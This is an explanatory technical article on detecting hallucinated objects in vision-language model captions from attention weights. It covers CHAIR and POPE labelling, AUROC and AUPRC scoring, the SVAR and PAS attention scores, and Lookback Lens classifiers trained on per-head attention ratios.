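# Detecting hallucinated objects from a vision-language model's attention to the image

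## How a vision-language model attends to an image, and what counts as a hallucinated object

Vision-language models are language models that also take an image as input and generate text about it, such as captions or answers to questions. They sometimes name objects that are not in the image, an error that researchers call object hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph that the captioning model Neural Baby Talk described as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The photograph shows the woman and the phone but no bench. A word that names an object is an object mention, so this caption has two real mentions and one hallucinated one.

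One family of detectors tries to catch hallucinated words like "bench" from the model's attention weights, which the model computes as it generates each word and which set how much each earlier piece of the input contributes at that step. Such a detector needs no second model or second run, so it can work while the model is still writing. Its value depends on whether attention weights can separate real mentions from hallucinated ones, and on whether a high weight on the image shows that the model relied on the image, meaning that its output would have changed if someone had removed or replaced the visual evidence. A detector could separate the two kinds of mention very well and still reveal nothing about reliance, if the weights reflected something else that correlates with hallucination.

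Earlier research on image captioning gives some reason to expect that a model's attention to the image can help detect hallucinated objects. Rohrbach and colleagues compared caption errors with the predictions of two simpler models, one given only the image and one given only the preceding words. One caption described a plate of broccoli "and a fork" when the image had no fork, and "fork" was the text-only model's top guess. Captioning models that hallucinated more also tended to make more of these text-driven errors. Those models predate today's vision-language models and had a different architecture, but the idea carries over. If a hallucinated word comes from the surrounding text, the model may attend more to text and less to the image when it produces that word.

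### From picture to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words that it represents as vectors. An image must be converted to the same form. In LLaVA, an open model that many of the detection studies use, an image encoder called CLIP divides the image into square patches and produces a vector for each. A small trained component, the projector, then converts each vector to the size and format of the language model's word vectors. The projector was a single matrix in the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, and is a two-layer neural network in LLaVA-1.5.

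The number of image tokens depends on the model's design. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, and its encoder turns that into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 image tokens (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). The later LLaVA-NeXT can encode up to five such groups for one image, or 2,880 tokens. MiniGPT-4 has only 32 image tokens, according to Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*. A small transformer between its encoder and language model condenses the whole picture into those 32 vectors. Each LLaVA-1.5 image token therefore corresponds to a particular patch of the picture, while a MiniGPT-4 image token has no fixed place in it. In Qwen3-VL, the number of tokens varies from one image to the next.

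The image tokens then join the text in a single sequence. In LLaVA they come before the user's instruction, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, and the model's output follows the instruction one token at a time. When the model predicts the *t*-th token of its caption, its input consists of *n* image tokens, *m* prompt tokens and the *t − 1* caption tokens it has already generated, for a total of *N = n + m + t − 1*.

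### What one attention head computes

The language model processes the sequence through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel. For each token, an attention head assigns a weight to every earlier token, which sets how much the token draws on it. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 1,024 separate sets of attention weights for every token it generates.

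To compute one set, a head derives a query vector *q* from the last position in the sequence and a key vector *k<sub>j</sub>* from each position *j*, including the last. It scores each position by how well the query and key match, then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(s_i)}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The head's output is the sum of a third set of vectors, the values, with the value at position *j* weighted by *a<sub>j</sub>*.

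When Jiang and colleagues measure an object word's attention to the image, their notation refers to the attention weights at the last position, from which the model predicts the word. That position holds the token before the object word. For "bench" in the caption above, it would be the position of "a."

Every weight is positive, and the weights of one head always sum to one. If we group them by source, then

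$$A_{\text{image}} + A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{generated}} = 1$$

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so giving more attention to one part of the input leaves less for the rest. Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the image, 0.50 to the prompt and 0.20 to the caption so far. If the caption's share rises to 0.40 and the prompt's stays the same, the image's share must fall to 0.10, even if the match between the query and each image token has not changed. Detectors that add up attention to the image (the Visual Attention Ratio, or VAR, and its sum over layers, SVAR) are therefore closely related to detectors that add up attention to the generated text. Within a head, the image and text shares would sum to 1 if the prompt received no attention.

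Attention is also divided among more tokens as the caption grows. If a head scored all positions equally and the prompt had 40 text tokens, LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens would receive 92% of the attention after 10 generated tokens and 80% after 100. The share for MiniGPT-4's 32 image tokens would fall from 39% to 19%. Real heads are far from uniform, but a falling image share doesn't necessarily mean that the model is treating the image differently.

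### Labelling mentions as real or hallucinated

To test a detector, researchers need to know which of the objects a model mentions are hallucinated. Most rely on CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. CHAIR uses COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which human annotators marked every object from 80 classes, such as person, dog, chair and dining table. COCO also has at least five human-written captions per image.

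CHAIR splits a generated caption into words, makes each word singular, and looks it up in a list of synonyms for the 80 classes. "Player" becomes person, and "puppy," "chihuahua" and "poodle" all become dog. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) explains that without this step, a model that wrote "dog" where the human caption had "puppy" would be counted as hallucinating. CHAIR handles two-word names separately so that a hot dog does not count as a dog. It then checks whether the class appears among the image's object annotations or in its human captions. It needs both sources because each is incomplete. Annotators marked dining tables, for instance, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which have no annotation of their own. The captions leave out many plainly visible objects. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone wrongly raised the hallucination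 rate.

The procedure was designed to grade captioning models, and it yields two rates: the share of object mentions that are hallucinated (one in three for the caption with the bench) and the share of captions with at least one hallucination. Detection research instead uses the classification of each mention as real or hallucinated. *MetaToken* (2024), for example, labels real objects 0 and hallucinated ones 1 for training and testing. Objects outside the 80 classes get no label, and neither do errors in colour, number or position.

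An attention detector scores tokens, so CHAIR's word labels have to be matched to tokens, and a name such as "fire hydrant" takes up several. Researchers usually score only the first token of the name. Jiang and colleagues did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B's detailed descriptions of 2,000 COCO images and obtained 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated mentions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, follow the same rule and also keep only the first mention of each object in a caption, reasoning that users want to know whether an object is there at all. A simple text search can pick the wrong token, for example by matching "table" in "tablecloth."

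String matching ignores context, which produces some well-known errors. Chen and colleagues found that "orange" was regularly counted as a hallucinated fruit when the caption used it for the colour, mainly in captions by Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B. They dropped the word from their main results and report that their conclusions are the same with it included. If a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, "people" is counted as a hallucinated object. CHAIR can also miss hallucinations. If the photo shows one person and the caption describes two, CHAIR counts both as correct because the class "person" is in the annotations. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *THRONE* that "toilet seat" matches the class "chair" because "seat" is on the synonym list.

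Kaul and colleagues compared CHAIR with human judgement on a sample of captions and estimated that 91% of its hallucination verdicts were correct. Their own method, in which language models read the caption and answer whether it implies that the object is present, reached 96%. At CHAIR's rate, about nine of every hundred objects labelled as hallucinations in a test set are not hallucinations, and a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. That is tolerable when comparing detectors whose scores are far apart, but it is a reason for caution when they differ by a point or two.

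### Scoring a detector

A detector scores each mention of an object, and a higher score indicates a more likely hallucination. Two standard metrics summarize the detector's performance without requiring a cut-off.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated mention gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Random scoring gives 50% on average. Suppose a caption has ten mentions, two of them hallucinated, and the detector ranks the hallucinated ones first and fourth. There are 16 ways to pair a hallucinated mention with a real one. The top-ranked hallucination scores higher than all eight real mentions, and the other scores higher than six, so AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%.

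AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is high when few correct mentions rank above the hallucinated ones. Precision is the share of flagged mentions that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of all hallucinations that the detector flags. In the same ranking, precision is 1/1 at the first hallucination and 2/4 at the second. Averaging these values, a common way to estimate the area, gives 75%. A detector that ranked mentions at random would score about 20% on a large sample, because about 20% of mentions are hallucinated.

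Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how rare hallucinations are. If each real mention in the example appeared four times with the same score, AUROC would still be 87.5%, but the second hallucination would rank tenth and AUPRC would drop to 60%. In the six models that Chen and colleagues mainly study, between 15% and 26% of mentions are hallucinated, so a high AUPRC is harder to reach than a high AUROC, and the AUPRC expected by chance differs from model to model.

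AUPRC also depends on which class researchers count as positive. Jiang and colleagues count *real* objects as positive and report an average precision of up to 88% for SVAR on LLaVA-1.5-7B. About 70% of their mentions are real, so a random ranking would score about 70%. Chen and colleagues count hallucinations as positive and report 51.9% for SVAR on the same model, where chance is 25.1%. The two results are therefore not directly comparable. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

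### Open captions and yes/no questions

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that CHAIR results change with the wording of the request. When they asked LLaVA for "a short caption," 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucination. When they asked for "a brief description," 62.7% did, and the captions were about 40% longer. They proposed POPE, a test that replaces captioning with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present. The other half are about absent objects, which are drawn at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. The third option is called adversarial because a model that relies on context will tend to answer yes.

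POPE's yes/no questions are easier to grade than free descriptions, but they measure something different. Kaul and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 both ways on the same photograph. When they asked what was happening, the model described a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a moving car, which they give as an example of hallucination in free description. It didn't mention a traffic light, but when they asked whether there was one, it wrongly said yes. Across 11 models, the rankings on POPE and on their own test of free descriptions had a correlation of only 0.2. The two kinds of test also give attention detectors different data. In a yes/no test, the object's name is in the question, so the detector uses the attention weights for the word "yes" or "no", and there is hardly any generated text to compete with the image for attention. A detector's results on captions are therefore weak evidence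 of how well it will work on POPE, and vice versa.

POPE takes its answers from COCO's annotations, which contain mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-label all 500 images in the benchmark. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Examples include a scooter labeled as a motorcycle and parsley labeled as broccoli. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong, often because annotators had overlooked a person in the background or behind glass. CHAIR inherits such errors wherever the human captions do not make up for them, so it can count a correct mention of an overlooked person as a hallucination.

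Label errors of this size can change a detector's score considerably. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a system for speeding up AI agents that inspect images, includes a score for how reliable each answer is. With the model DeepEyes-7B, that score had an AUROC of 80.5% on POPE's original labels and 89.6% on the corrected labels, for the same answers. The nine-point difference is larger than the gap between many competing detectors, though part of it may come from leaving out the ambiguous questions, which are probably the hardest to score. The result concerns yes/no answers, so it can't be used to correct scores for captions.

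## Scores that add up attention to image tokens or to earlier text

The simplest attention detectors reduce all the attention weights behind a word to one number. Jiang and colleagues add up the attention to the image and treat a low total as a sign of hallucination. A later score, PAS, adds up the attention to the caption written so far, and a high total is the warning sign. Newer work, such as *VisER* (2026), uses both as baselines.

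### Attention to the image

The building block is the Visual Attention Ratio (VAR), the share of one head's attention that goes to all image tokens together. For the *t*-th caption token *y<sub>t</sub>*, head *h* in layer *ℓ* has

$$\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(\ell,h)}(N, i)$$

where *A(N, i)* is the weight that the head gives to image token *i* from position *N = n + m + t − 1*, the last one in the sequence when the model predicts *y<sub>t</sub>*. LLaVA-1.5-7B produces 1,024 such values per word, one for each head. The Summed Visual Attention Ratio (SVAR) condenses those from a chosen range of layers, counting from layer 0. With *H* heads per layer and layers 5 to 18,

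$$\text{SVAR}_{5\text{-}18}(y_t) = \sum_{\ell=5}^{18} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y_t)$$

To score "bench" in "sitting on a bench," the detector takes the attention weights of the 448 heads in these 14 layers. For each head, it adds up the weights on the 576 image tokens to get a VAR value. It then averages the 32 values within each layer and adds the 14 averages to get the SVAR. The SVAR ranges from 0, if no head attends to the image, to 14, if every head attends only to the image. The detector flags a mention if its SVAR falls below a threshold that the user chooses.

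Jiang and colleagues tested SVAR on real and hallucinated mentions from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. Real mentions had a mean SVAR of 1.70 and hallucinated ones 1.25. Over 14 layers, that is about 12% of the average head's attention for a real object and 9% for a hallucinated one. Both shares are small, given that the image supplies most of the tokens. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the reported t-statistic of 32.4 implies a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap a good deal. SVAR's AUROC was about 74%. Internal Confidence, a detector that searches the image tokens for traces of the object's name, scored about nine points lower on the same mentions.

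Results on three other models were similar, except for Shikra:

| Model | Layers | Mean SVAR, real | Mean SVAR, hallucinated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 75% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 3–14 | 2.25 | 1.67 | 74% |
| Shikra-7B | 3–13 | 5.86 | 5.43 | 68% |

Shikra's heads place about half of their attention on the image whether or not the object is real. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such high values in nearly every layer make SVAR less sensitive. Internal Confidence did slightly better than SVAR on this model, at 70%. Averaging over heads also discards information, since a classifier trained on the separate VAR values does better than SVAR.

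### Why layers 5 to 18

Jiang and colleagues chose the layers by averaging VAR over all real mentions for each attention head in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attention to the image stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26. It was also high in layer 0, but not in layer 0 of MiniGPT-4 or Shikra.

Jiang and colleagues then divided this stretch of layers using the logit lens, a technique that passes an intermediate vector through the model's output layer to read it as a word. The output of the attention step contributed little to predicting the correct object word in layers 5 to 18, and much more in layers 19 to 26. The logit lens also read the image tokens as words unrelated to their patches of the picture up to layer 18, and as fitting words after that. They concluded that the model first carries visual information over to the word it is about to write, in layers 5 to 18, and then interprets it.

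In one example caption, the model hallucinated "people" and "fire hydrant." Heads in layers 5 to 18 attended less to the image for these words than for "bus" and "car," which were in the image, so SVAR covers those layers. The same team also reduced hallucinations by increasing attention to the image in those layers.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are somewhat subjective. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) describes nearly the same layers, 3 to 19, as a stage in which text receives most of the attention. Both descriptions can be true if the image receives only about a tenth of the attention. The best range also differs between models. Chen and colleagues searched for it on 500 training images and chose layers 1 to 7 for InstructBLIP-7B, 1 to 10 for InternVL2-8B and 2 to 21 for Qwen3-VL-8B. These ranges start almost at the bottom of the network, so the middle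 layers aren't a reliable choice for SVAR on a new model.

### Attention to the model's own text

In *PAS*, Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured attention to the caption tokens that the model has already written. They call these tokens the "prelim," short for preliminary output, and their detector the Prelim Attention Score (PAS). They hypothesize that when a model cannot make out what a picture shows, because its vision is weak or the image is noisy, it infers the next object from its own text. For example, it may add a fork because the caption already mentions a plate and a knife. Because the text is incomplete and may contain errors, objects inferred this way are more often wrong.

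If the hypothesis is right, the image should have little influence on the prediction of a hallucinated word. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues express this influence as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *v* be the image, *q* the prompt, *y<sub>&lt;t</sub>* the caption so far and *Y<sub>t</sub>* the model's prediction for the next token. Then

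$$I(v; Y_t \mid y_{<t}, q) = H(Y_t \mid y_{<t}, q) - H(Y_t \mid y_{<t}, q, v)$$

Here *H* is entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as it spreads its probability over more candidates. The first term is the model's uncertainty given only the text, and the second is its uncertainty given the text and the image. The detector reverses the sign of this difference, so its score is higher when the image reduces the uncertainty less. Mutual information is an average over possible images, but the detector computes the second term for only one. The difference can therefore be negative for a single word, if the model is less certain with the image than with the text alone.

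The second term comes directly from the model. To estimate the first, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues keep the prompt and the caption so far, replace the photograph with each image from a fixed set in turn, and average the resulting next-token probabilities. The set contains one randomly chosen image for each object class, giving 80 images for COCO and 20 for Pascal VOC, another collection of annotated photographs. If "bench" is about as likely with the substitute images as with the original, the text was enough to produce it.

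Entropy can miss a change in the prediction. Suppose that only two words are possible. With the substitute images, the model gives "cup" 10% and "bottle" 90%. With the actual image, it gives "cup" 90% and "bottle" 10%. The image has reversed the prediction, yet both distributions have the same entropy and the difference is zero. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions word by word and comes to about 2.5 bits in this example. A third version considers only the word that the model actually wrote:

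$$D_{\text{logit}}(y_t) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} z(y_t \mid v_k, q, y_{<t}) \;-\; z(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t})$$

The logit *z* is the word's raw score before softmax turns it into a probability, and *v<sub>1</sub>* to *v<sub>L</sub>* are the substitute images. If the word names a real object, its logit should drop sharply when the object's picture is gone, making *D*<sub>logit</sub> strongly negative, but if the word comes from the text, its logit should drop only a little.

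These three scores come close to measuring causal reliance because they replace the visual evidence and record the effect on the output. They also take a lot of computation. With 80 substitute images, the method needs about 81 times as much as writing the caption, which is too much for everyday use.

PAS is the cheap replacement. It averages over the heads of layer 0 and adds up the attention to the *t − 1* caption tokens before the object word:

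$$\text{PAS}(y_t) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \; \sum_{j=n+m+1}^{n+m+t-1} A^{(0,h)}(r, j)$$

Here *r* is the position from which the detector reads the weights, and it differs between the formulas for VAR and PAS. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Seeing or guessing?* (2026), a hallucination is less likely the closer PAS is to zero. By that rule, an object named in the first word would never be flagged, because there is no earlier text to attend to and PAS would be zero.

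Hoang-Xuan and colleagues argue for using attention because it is the only way information passes between tokens and because softmax turns the weights into shares of a fixed total. That argument applies to all of the model's layers together, but PAS uses only the first, layer 0. They chose it because it tended to give the best detection when they compared layers on COCO, a result they relate to earlier findings that the first layers gather information and later ones process it. But the best layer varied by model in Chen and colleagues' search: layer 0 for InstructBLIP-7B, layer 9 for InternVL2-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and layer 14 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

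### How the scores compare

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested the scores on three models with 7 billion parameters each, using 5,000 COCO images and 5,823 from Pascal VOC. The table gives AUROC in percent, with COCO first and Pascal VOC second:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image swapping, entropy | 71.7 / 76.4 | 84.0 / 82.8 | 64.9 / 67.2 | 74.5 |
| Image swapping, KL divergence | 73.8 / 81.1 | 86.5 / 86.2 | 73.1 / 80.4 | 80.2 |
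| Image swapping, logit | 76.6 / 81.9 | 88.1 / 87.4 | 79.0 / 80.3 | 82.2 |
| SVAR | 81.5 / 82.9 | 88.0 / 84.5 | 71.9 / 72.9 | 80.3 |
| PAS | 84.2 / 85.1 | 85.6 / 85.4 | 84.5 / 85.3 | 85.0 |

PAS has the best average and varies least between models. Its lead over SVAR comes mostly from Shikra, where it is more than 12 points ahead. On the other two models, PAS averages 85.1% and SVAR 84.2%, and on MiniGPT-4 the logit score beats both. Chen and colleagues found no overall winner either, with SVAR averaging 81.3% and PAS 81.2% across their six models. PAS did better on the two LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, and SVAR on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

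SVAR reached about 81% on LLaVA-1.5-7B in both of these later tests, against 74% in the original one. Differences in test set-up can therefore change the result for the same score and model by about seven points. One possible reason for the gap is that Chen and colleagues count only the first mention of each object.

PAS was meant to approximate the image-swapping scores, so it is odd that it does better than they do on LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the image-swapping scores, which use a limited set of photographs to stand in for all possible images. That is plausible, since many COCO photographs contain people, for instance. Swapping the image therefore often leaves a person in view, and a correct mention of a person can look as if it came from the text. But PAS could also do better because it responds to something else that accompanies hallucination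 and has little to do with the image's influence on the word.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues see the success of both kinds of score as strong support for their hypothesis. The image-swapping results do support it, since they show that hallucinated words tend to depend less on the picture. But they don't show that PAS measures this dependence, because two scores can both detect hallucinations while flagging different mentions. Los Alamos, where several of the researchers work, describes PAS as an indication of how strongly the model relied on its own earlier words, and mentions medical imaging and remote sensing as possible uses. The AUROC figures support the weaker claim that PAS can be used as a warning signal.

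### Why almost any kind of token will do

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tried the attention to each other part of the input as a detector. Besides the image, the instruction and the caption so far, they counted the start token, a fixed marker at the beginning of every sequence. Hallucinated objects went with more attention to the caption and less attention to the other three. These are the AUROC figures on COCO, in percent:

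| Attention to | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 0** | | | |
| Caption so far (PAS) | 84.2 | 85.6 | 84.5 |
| Instruction | 83.9 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Image | 84.1 | 85.3 | 77.0 |
| Start token | 83.1 | 85.4 | 82.1 |
| **Average of all layers** | | | |
| Caption so far | 83.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| Instruction | 79.7 | 86.3 | 84.6 |
| Image | 75.0 | 88.7 | 72.4 |
| Start token | 74.0 | 74.9 | 55.5 |

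At layer 0 of LLaVA-1.5, all four scores give between 83% and 84%. The start token and the instruction are the same for every picture, so they contain no information about which objects are present. Yet attention to them detects hallucinations about as well as attention to the image does.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues point to softmax, which makes the shares depend on each other. Let *Z* be the sum of exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*) over a group of tokens, where *s<sub>j</sub>* is the match between the query and token *j*. The image's share in one head is then

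$$A_{\text{image}} = \frac{Z_{\text{image}}}{Z_{\text{start}} + Z_{\text{image}} + Z_{\text{instruction}} + Z_{\text{caption}}}$$

and the other shares have the same denominator. If only *Z*<sub>caption</sub> grows, the other three shares shrink by the same factor. Any of them could then serve as the detector, with almost the same ranking of mentions. Suppose instead that the match with the image became weaker and nothing else changed. The image's share would fall, but the shares of the start token and the instruction would rise. In the data they fall along with the image's share. At layer 0, then, the pattern suggests that the caption draws more attention, and gives little reason to think that the image draws less.

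The formula doesn't show why *Z*<sub>caption</sub> is larger for hallucinated words. The earlier caption tokens may each match the query better, or there may be more of them, since hallucinated objects tend to come later in the caption.

The attention shares add up to 1 in every layer, but this alone doesn't make the four detectors equally good. When Hoang-Xuan and colleagues averaged over all layers, the start token's AUROC fell to 74.0% on LLaVA-1.5 and to 55.5% on Shikra, barely above chance. The four detectors agree at layer 0 because the attention that doesn't go to the caption is divided in much the same way from one mention to the next. In deeper layers this division varies more, so a detector's performance depends on which tokens it counts.

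This weakens the argument that attention to earlier text is a more direct signal than attention to the image. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues base that argument on the averages at layer 0, which are 84.8% for the caption and 82.1% for the image. Nearly all of that difference comes from Shikra. The differences on the other two models are 0.1 and 0.3 points, which are too small to be meaningful with CHAIR's labels. The average for the instruction is 84.7%, almost the same as for the caption.

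The table also shows that attention to the image at layer 0 alone detects LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations better (84.1%) than SVAR does with layers 5 to 18 (81.5%). In Jiang and colleagues' rationale for SVAR, layer 0 comes before the stage in which the model gathers visual information for the word, so SVAR's success is weak evidence for that rationale.

Whether a score adds up attention or averages it also matters. *AdaIAT* (2026) compared 22,015 real and 9,473 hallucinated object tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 10,000 COCO images. In layers 5 to 18, real object tokens gave more attention to each earlier caption token, on average, than hallucinated ones did, and the paper proposes reducing hallucinations by raising attention to the generated text. This finding and the PAS finding can both be correct, although they seem to conflict, because PAS is a total, and a total can be higher even when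 the average is lower. A word that gives 0.5% of its attention to each of 20 earlier tokens has a total of 10%, while one that gives 0.3% to each of 100 has a total of 30%. The two findings also come from different layers. If both are correct, a high PAS doesn't mean that each earlier word gets unusually high attention.

### Which position the weights come from

LLaVA-1.5 predicts "bench" at the position of "a." To continue the caption, it then takes "bench" as its next input and computes attention weights at that word's position. A detector can use the weights from either position.

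Jiang and colleagues' formula for VAR uses the position of "a," but they describe the weights as those of the newly generated token. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' formula for PAS uses the position of "bench," or *r = n + m + t* in the notation above. But they also state that the four shares add up to 1, which is exactly true only one position earlier, because at its own position "bench" also attends to itself, and that weight belongs to none of the four groups. Chen and colleagues describe both scores as attention from the generated token. *HALMES* (2026), a method for deciding when to intervene against hallucinations, measures attention at the current decoding position and follows it over the tokens that lead up to the object word, as any system must if it is to stop a hallucination before it appears.

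Weights at the position of "a" can influence the choice of "bench," but the model computes the weights at the position of "bench" only after it has made that choice. These later weights may still be useful for detection. For example, a query computed from the word "bench" might match the image tokens better if the picture contains a bench. However, such a detector would check a word the model has already chosen, while the image-swapping scores and the hypothesis behind PAS are about how the model came to predict it.

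At layer 0, no attention step has happened yet, so the query depends only on the current token and its position in the sequence. At the position of "a," the query is the same whether the model is about to write "bench" or "dog." Any difference in PAS between real and hallucinated mentions must therefore come from the position or from the earlier tokens, including how many there are. At the position of "bench," the query also depends on the object's name, so PAS could reflect that models hallucinate some objects more often than others.

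With either position, the model computes its layer-0 weights before the deeper layers process the image at that step. If the model does switch to relying on its own text when it cannot recognize what is in the image, these weights cannot reflect the switch itself, only conditions that make it more likely, such as a long caption.

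## Classifiers trained on per-head attention ratios

SVAR and PAS give every head in the chosen layers equal weight. A trained classifier instead takes one number per head and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each head and whether that weight is positive or negative. The approach comes from research on text-only language models. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studied cases in which a model is given a document containing the correct facts but still writes something the document doesn't support.

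### Lookback Lens

Suppose the model has read *c* context tokens and has generated *g* tokens of its answer. For each head, the detector compares the average weight on a context token with the average weight on a generated token:

$$\bar{A}_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i \in \text{context}} a_i, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{j \in \text{generated}} a_j, \qquad \text{LR} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

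An attention head's lookback ratio is 0.5 when the head gives context tokens and generated tokens the same average weight, and higher when it gives context tokens more.

Chuang and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, so every generated token yields 1,024 ratios. To score a span of text, they average each head's ratio over the span's tokens and pass the resulting vector **v** to a logistic regression:

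$$P(\text{factual}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v} + b)}}$$

Training sets the offset *b* and the vector **w**, which contains one coefficient per head. More attention from a head to the context raises the span's factuality score if that head's coefficient is positive and lowers it if the coefficient is negative.

The training data consisted of 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions, all written by the model. Each question came with three documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o marked the unsupported phrases and judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 97% of a sample of summaries and 94% of a sample of answers. Chuang and colleagues decided against an existing dataset in which people had written the true examples and GPT-3.5 the false ones, because a classifier could learn to distinguish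 human text from GPT-3.5 text.

They tested the classifier in two settings. With given spans, it scores phrases that GPT-4o marked as unsupported against stretches of text without any such phrase. With sliding windows, it scores every run of eight tokens, and a window counts as hallucinated if it overlaps a marked phrase. The main comparison is with a classifier trained on hidden states, the vectors of 4,096 numbers that one layer passes to the next. The table shows AUROC in percent for hidden states from layer 28:

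| Trained on | Classifier input | Given spans, same task | Given spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Lookback ratios | 91.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Questions | Hidden states | 91.4 | 83.6 | 97.3 | 57.7 |
| Summaries | Lookback ratios | 88.8 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries | Hidden states | 83.3 | 84.7 | 95.2 | 58.8 |

On given spans, neither hidden states nor lookback ratios transfer clearly better to the other task. On sliding windows, hidden states score about ten points higher than lookback ratios within a task, but seven to eight points lower on the other task. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the hidden-state classifier overfits its training data. Overlap between windows could also add to its lead within a task. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so a classifier that can recognise particular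 words would have an advantage if windows from one response were in both the training and test data. The transfer scores avoid this problem, but lookback ratios reach only 66% on transfer.

Scores are much higher on given spans because the task is easier when someone has already marked where the suspicious phrase begins and ends. The classifier may also be partly responding to span length, since correct spans can be whole responses while hallucinated ones are phrases, and an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few.

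Chuang and colleagues also retrained the classifier on selected heads. The ten heads with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, gave an AUROC of 71.2% when transferring from questions to summaries. The top hundred gave 82.8%, close to the 85.3% for all heads. The hundred heads with the most positive coefficients gave only 75.4%, and the hundred with the most negative gave 74.4%, so the classifier needs both kinds. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that positive heads tie the answer to the document and negative heads keep it consistent with what the model has already written.

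The classifier can also guide the model as it generates text. At each step, the attention weights are the same for every candidate next token, so they can't help choose between them. Chuang and colleagues therefore had the model draft eight continuations of eight tokens each and kept the one with the best classifier score. On a second set of news articles, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%.

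### Moving a classifier to another model

A classifier with one coefficient per head works only on a model with matching heads. Chuang and colleagues tried to transfer theirs from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 1,600 heads. They ran both models on the same texts and fitted a linear regression, which needs no new labels, to predict the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. On questions with given spans, the transferred classifier reached 80.6%, while one trained directly on the larger model reached 93.3%. When the task also changed, the transferred classifier reached 73.5% on summaries and 78.2% on questions, compared with about 84% for classifiers trained on the larger model.

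Those two models belong to the same family, whereas *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the lookback ratios at matching layer and head numbers were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Head 13 of layer 30, for example, had a ratio near the maximum in Llama-2 and near zero in Mistral.

Shuffling the heads within a layer does not change the function the layer computes, as long as the layer's output weights are rearranged to fit. A head's number therefore has no meaning of its own, and there is no reason to expect heads with the same number to match across models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues built a classifier that ignores how heads are numbered within a layer. It beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 AUROC points on language models it had not seen in training. Their tests covered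 16 language models and only text.

### When the context is an image

The lookback ratio also applies to a vision-language model if the image tokens take the place of the document. But an image usually has far more tokens than the caption, so the choice between summing and averaging attention is important.

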